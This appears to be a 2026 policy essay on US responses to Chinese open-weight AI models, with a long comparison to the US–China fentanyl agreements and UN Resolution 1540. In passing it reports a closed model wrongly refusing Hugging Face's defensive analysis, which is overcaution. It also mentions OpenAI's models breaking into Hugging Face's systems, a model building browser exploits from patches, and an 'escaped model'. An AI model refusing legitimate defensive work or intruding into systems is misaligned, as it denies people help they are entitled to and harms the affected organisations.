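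After Moonshot launched K3, officials also accused the company of theft, alleging that it had distilled Fable 5. Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied the allegation. In Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that Fable 5 could have had much effect, given the timing. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when K3 launched, and Washington had kept it offline for 18 days of that time.

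US officials considered several responses. In 2025, the Commerce Department examined whether to put Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have effectively required a government license to use their technology. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was also considering limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. Just Security lists a national emergency declaration as another idea. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

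The latest idea is milder. In November three people told Reuters that the administration might make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, responded that most of its AI comes from the United States and that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. As of November, the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

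American companies opposed restrictions in two letters in July. In one, sent on 22 July, almost 200 startups in the new Little Tech Association asked Trump and other officials not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The startups wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, The Next Web reported in *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

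The larger letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out two days later and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. It defends open weights in general and does not mention Chinese models. Nvidia and Meta signed at the start. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights because they sell chips, cloud services or software to people who run open-weight models.

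Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. He would rather limit chip exports to China, prevent distillation and require stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed (Fortune, 2026).

The American proposals would do little to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals. Hackers will not disclose that they used Qwen in an attack, and a ban on American companies using K3 would not affect copies in other countries. The proposals could also make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. If Washington restricts Chinese open-weight models but not equally capable American ones, Chinese officials will have good reason to see American safety concerns as an excuse for protecting American companies.

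### The case for open weights

The industry letter argues that openness makes AI safer because many researchers can examine a model and find its weaknesses. The argument has some merit, since AISI says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. But the letter's comparison with open-source software is limited. Users can protect themselves from a flaw in a web browser by installing an update, whereas publishing a safer version of a model that will help plan a cyberattack does not protect anyone from a criminal who keeps the old one.

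Open-weight models can also help defenders directly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with a closed American model, which refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Just Security reports that Hugging Face then succeeded with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Closed providers could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, but a small company may not have approval when it is attacked.

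The most obvious benefit of open-weight models is competition. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Its developer, Moonshot, reports roughly equal results for the two. Customers can also change hosts without changing models, and no developer can withdraw a model they rely on. That security would probably appeal to Europeans who lost access to Fable in June.

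Poorer countries have the most to gain from models they do not have to rent from a foreign company. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without an internet connection. Alibaba's Qwen models have nearly one billion downloads, and Chatham House sees cheap, downloadable models as a large part of China's appeal to developing countries.

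A limit on the most capable models need not affect a cassava model small enough to run on a phone, but it would affect a university or hospital that wanted to run something as good as K3. Governments in Africa or Asia might also reasonably object to Washington and Beijing deciding who counts as a vetted user. Some would then have more reason to support an open-weight developer of their own, which is the third-country problem in the worked example.

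### The case for limits

A government can lift a delay on a harmless model but cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. The industry letter concedes this risk but argues that defenders need equally capable models. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

An Epoch AI experiment supports his doubts. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model worked out what each one repaired and built an attack on the unrepaired version. Epoch AI reports that the model succeeded against six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaw, but their users were still exposed until the update arrived.

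Some supporters of open models are having second thoughts. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in late October became known as "Black October". Lambert, who had defended K3 against the charge of distillation, responded with the essay *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the disclosures showed that AI's cyber risks were beginning to materialize, but he also saw the heavy workload of emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Disclosing a flaw is partly good news because people can then begin to repair it.

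Safeguards on open-weight models also remain poor. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks involving cyberattacks and potentially dangerous biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Training a model to refuse more often would mostly stop careless or unskilled users, since others could undo the training.

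For these reasons, safety tests for every sufficiently capable model seem better than a rule based on a model's nationality. Just Security proposes that the United States let Chinese and American models onto its market only if they pass the same tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. That would be fairer than a ban on Chinese models and would work well for hosted services, but it would work badly for open weights if the tests came after release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu released the model. An American test could prevent the spread of a dangerous Chinese model only if Beijing made the developer wait for the result.

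## The US–China fentanyl agreements as a precedent

The United States and China have already tried an agreement that depended on China changing how its private companies behaved. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 100 times as potent as morphine. In the 2010s, small Chinese chemical firms sold it to Americans online and shipped it by mail. American police could not arrest sellers in China, so Washington asked Beijing to stop them. Beijing passed the main law Washington wanted, and direct shipments nearly ended. But American fentanyl deaths kept rising for four years, because Mexican gangs began making the drug from Chinese chemicals.

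### Xi's promise and the 2019 law

Trump and Xi reached the agreement over dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018. The White House said Xi would make fentanyl a controlled substance, so that anyone selling it to Americans would face "China's maximum penalty under the law", according to Caixin Global's *Xi Pledges to Control Drug That Killed 29,000 Americans Last Year* (2018). China's Foreign Ministry promised to control "the entire category of fentanyl-type substances", as WPTV's *China agrees to make fentanyl a controlled substance after talks with US* reported. China already controlled fentanyl itself, so the real concession was the promise to control the entire category.

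The category matters because a chemist can slightly alter the fentanyl molecule to produce a new drug, called an analogue, that no law names yet. In *Synthetic Opioids*, a 2021 study by GAO, the audit arm of the US Congress, law enforcement groups compared banning analogues one at a time to "whack-a-mole". Adding a single analogue to the American list typically took more than a year. The United States therefore put the whole class under temporary control in February 2018. China's class-wide law took effect on 1 May 2019, five months after the dinner, and American officials considered its definition slightly broader than theirs.

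### Shipments before and after the law

China was the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017. Serletis, in a briefing for the US International Trade Commission, described the sellers as small suppliers dealing mostly with individuals and small criminal networks, often for Bitcoin. GAO's figures show how sharply that trade then fell. (The American fiscal year begins in October.)

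| Seizures of fentanyl and its analogues at US ports of entry | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2020, to July |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 352 | 10 |
| From Mexico | 220 | 669 |
| From all countries, monthly average | 66 | 92 |

Even the count of ten seizures from China overstates how much was still arriving. Officers made three of the seizures in 2017 but recorded them late, and four involved substances that turned out not to be controlled.

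Most of this fall came before the law, so the law cannot have directly caused it. Monthly seizures from China dropped from 76 in December 2017 to 3 in May 2018, a year before the law took effect and more than six months before Xi made his promise. GAO could not determine how much the law had contributed. Beijing may have warned chemical companies that a ban was coming, though American officials could not say when. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had also announced its own class-wide ban in December 2017, and better mail screening may have pushed traffickers onto other routes. Seizures are an imperfect measure, since they count only what officers find.

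The law may better explain why the trade never came back. The State Department reported in March 2025 that it had detected almost no fentanyl coming directly from China since 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). The effects of a brief crackdown would probably not have lasted that long. But by then Mexican gangs had taken over the market, so Chinese sellers also had less reason to return.

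### From the drug to its ingredients

The gangs made their fentanyl from precursor chemicals, most of which they bought from China. According to GAO's *Illicit Fentanyl* (2025), about 68% of the fentanyl that the Department of Homeland Security seized in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 came from Mexico, and about 84% of the precursors the department seized came from China. The precursor figure largely leaves out chemicals that went straight to Mexico.

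Fentanyl killed about 29,000 Americans in 2017. In the 12 months to June 2023, synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed 77,695. The agreement did not cause that increase, and deaths might have risen faster if Chinese sellers had kept selling fentanyl. The 2019 law was supposed to reduce the supply of fentanyl, but it mostly changed who carried out the last stage of production.

Fentanyl precursors are harder to control than fentanyl itself. Many have lawful industrial uses. Others are "designer" precursors, which chemists invent so that a buyer can turn them into a controlled chemical in one more step. When a government bans one ingredient, sellers can switch to the one before it in the recipe. The United Nations began putting fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, added three more in March 2022 and had listed seven by May 2026. China finished controlling all of them only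 in June 2025.

### Cooperation stops over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing retaliated by suspending cooperation on drugs, along with climate talks and several military contacts, although the dispute had nothing to do with fentanyl. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drugs, and Washington took a Chinese police forensic institute off a trade blacklist, as Beijing had wanted.

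The suspension stopped the exchange of information, but the 2019 law stayed in force, so Chinese companies still could not legally export fentanyl. Direct shipments did not resume, and the law was much more durable than cooperation between the two police forces.

That cooperation matters because the sellers are small and hard to find. In 2023 the DEA told China's police about a suspicious trade in chemicals. Three years later a court in Wuhan sentenced a man named Xia to six years in prison and his son to five and a half, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). They had organized the sale of 123 batches for about 1.69 million yuan, or roughly $2,000 a batch. A business that small is so easy to replace that someone else could have entered the trade long before the verdict.

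The US government has also reduced its own ability to find such people. The DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, apparently to save resources, and kept only those in Beijing and Hong Kong.

### The bargains of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods, accusing Beijing of failing to stop money launderers and suppliers of fentanyl precursors. He doubled it in March. Beijing replied that the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation on drugs. Under a deal the two presidents made in South Korea in October, Trump halved the tariff and China agreed to restrict the precursor chemicals.

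The following month, MOFCOM and other agencies began requiring permits to export 13 precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada. These were China's first such controls on exports to North America. China added three chemicals in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, and two more in September, according to ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) put the new total at 18.

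The timing suggests that Beijing treats each new control partly as something to offer at a summit. The dates do not prove that officials deliberately delayed the controls, because governments often save good news for summits and traffickers' recipes change. The tariff was not the only incentive, since Beijing tightened its controls twice after the US Supreme Court struck the tariff down in February 2026.

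The controls seem to have had some effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA believes that some Chinese companies may now be reluctant to supply controlled precursors and that many fentanyl producers in Mexico may be struggling to get key ingredients. A permit rule works best on established firms with something to lose, since sellers who mislabel precursors will not apply for permits.

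### Could not or would not?

The two governments disagree about why the trade in precursors lasted so long. In April 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused Beijing of subsidizing it. PBS's *House panel says China subsidizes fentanyl production to fuel crisis* (2024) reports that investigators found a Chinese government website listing tax rebates for companies that made certain fentanyl precursors and other synthetic drugs and sold them abroad. Axios' *China's government is helping fuel the U.S. fentanyl crisis, House panel reveals* (2024) quotes the committee's conclusion that China "directly subsidizes" the manufacture and export of these materials.

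A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington answered that China was already cracking down on precursor smuggling and had not caused the American crisis. The Chinese government generally argues that the real problem is American demand for drugs.

The rebates are the committee's best evidence of unwillingness, because a government needs no inspectors or police to stop paying a rebate. They do not prove that Beijing meant to harm Americans, since China refunds tax on a huge range of exports and an official may have drawn up the list carelessly. The 2022 suspension also points to unwillingness, because Beijing withdrew help that it was able to give.

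Other evidence suggests that China lacks the capacity to control the trade. In 2022 an American commission on opioid trafficking concluded that China's chemical and drug industries had "outpaced the government's efforts to regulate them", according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2024). China sells more chemicals than any other country, and its police would have to find a few illegal parcels in an enormous legal trade.

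The State Department's 2025 report called China's enforcement "uneven and opaque" and said that in many instances China had not acted against companies selling chemicals that were not yet on any control list. A 2026 case shows that Chinese police can act against such sales, and quickly, once they have names. In May the American side gave them information on two suspects, which the police connected to an investigation already under way. By mid-August they had arrested 21 people and seized unlisted precursors, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). However, the case involved synthetic cannabinoids, a different family of drugs from fentanyl, and Xinhua is a state agency describing a success.

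Beijing could probably have stopped most of the firms it knew about, but it could not have found all the others without much more effort. It had little reason to make that effort, since very few Chinese people were dying of fentanyl.

### Why American deaths fell

Deaths from synthetic opioids fell to about 37,393 in 2025, less than half the peak. Vangelov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption in the fentanyl supply explains much of the fall up to the end of 2024, and that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Part of their evidence is that seized fentanyl powder became less pure as deaths fell.

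In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation region by region. Between July 2022 and September 2023, measured purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%, yet deaths fell in three of the four regions, including by 45% in the Midwest. Purity and deaths then fell together in all four regions. But overdose deaths tracked consumer price inflation more closely than they tracked purity, although inflation cannot directly cause an overdose. The purity figures are also less reliable because the DEA temporarily concentrated on large wholesale samples, which tend to be purer. The researchers concluded that national purity alone does not explain the decline.

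The timing also makes it hard to credit the agreement with the proposed disruption, which began around May 2023, when China had suspended cooperation and the Woodside summit was still six months away. If Chinese officials caused it, they did so without an agreement. The later controls may have helped keep supplies low, but treatment, changes in drug use and the gangs' own troubles could also have contributed.

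### What carries over to AI

An agreement on AI would similarly require Beijing to make private firms give up something profitable, but the firms and their products are very different.

| | Fentanyl precursors | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many small firms and brokers | About five leading American labs and a dozen leading Chinese developers |
| Supply | Every batch of the drug needs more chemicals | Users can copy published weights without limit |
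| Interception | Customs officers can seize a shipment | Nobody can recall a published model |
| Identification | A laboratory can analyze a sample | Testers must find out what a model can do |

The best reason to expect an AI agreement to work better than the fentanyl agreements is that there are few AI developers. Chinese officials already know the companies, all of which have offices, investors and data centres to lose, whereas enforcing the fentanyl agreements meant looking for sellers as small as a father and son selling $2,000 batches.

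On the other hand, China's export permits could still affect the next batch of fentanyl, even though they came six years after production had moved to Mexico. A ban on publishing an AI model, however, has to come before the model is released.

Companies could respond to AI restrictions with substitution, as they did with fentanyl. After 2019 Chinese firms stopped selling the finished drug and supplied the ingredients instead. If the two governments forbade companies to publish models that are very good at hacking, a developer could publish a strong general model that just passes the test, and someone abroad could give it the last stage of training. This would work only if that last stage were cheap, which may be true of some skills and not of others. A fixed limit on size has the same weakness as a list of banned chemicals, because developers can build models just below it. The solution for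 fentanyl was to ban the whole class, which chemists can define by molecular structure, but a class of dangerous models is much harder to define.

Suppliers in other countries can also replace Chinese ones. American intelligence agencies now name India alongside China as a main source of fentanyl precursors. The same could happen with AI, though building a frontier model takes far more money and skill than making precursors.

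The 2022 suspension is an even more direct warning, because either government could break off the AI dialogue in the same way, over tariffs or Taiwan. The incident channel would be most valuable during a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing would also be most tempted to stop answering. China has more at stake in AI than it had in fentanyl, because an escaped model could damage its own hospitals and banks. A suspension would therefore hurt China more, but that does not rule one out, since in 2022 Beijing also broke off military contacts that protected both sides.

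### An agreement that requires domestic law

The fentanyl agreement left each government to decide which laws to pass and when. The UN Security Council took a stricter approach to weapons of mass destruction in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network that had sold nuclear technology abroad. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* obliges every country to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also control their borders and exports, and punish people who break the export rules. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, including those that had no part in the decision. The United States and China both voted in favour.

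Most countries have at least submitted the first report, which the Council asked for within six months. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had done so, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), but the other eight had sent nothing in almost 22 years. About 157 had named an official as a point of contact.

These numbers are weak evidence of enforcement, because a government can report a law that its police don't enforce. The 1540 Committee, which the Council set up to monitor the resolution, reported "significant progress" in November 2025 but called full and effective implementation "a long-term task". Its next comprehensive review is due by December 2027.

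The committee is also poorly equipped to press countries to comply. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Security Council Report describes a dispute in which the United States wanted to give the experts more freedom and Russia wanted them under strict direction. Any member government can block the experts' work by objecting to their proposals. The resolution sets no penalty for countries that fail to comply.

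A similar resolution on AI would have the large advantage over a bilateral deal of binding countries such as France and Switzerland, where developers also publish model weights. But it would be much harder to agree on. Hardly any company has a lawful reason to make nerve agents, so governments gave up little by banning them in private hands. Open-weight models, by contrast, have millions of lawful users, and both Washington and Beijing want their own companies' models to spread.

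Resolution 1540 already covers a small part of the problem. Someone who used any AI model to make a biological weapon would break the laws that the resolution requires countries to have. It also requires countries to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could help someone make such a weapon. A government that put the weights of a dangerous model on its list could argue that the resolution obliged it to keep them secure. But the resolution does not specify which technology countries must list, so a government that wanted its companies to publish such a model could leave the weights off its list.
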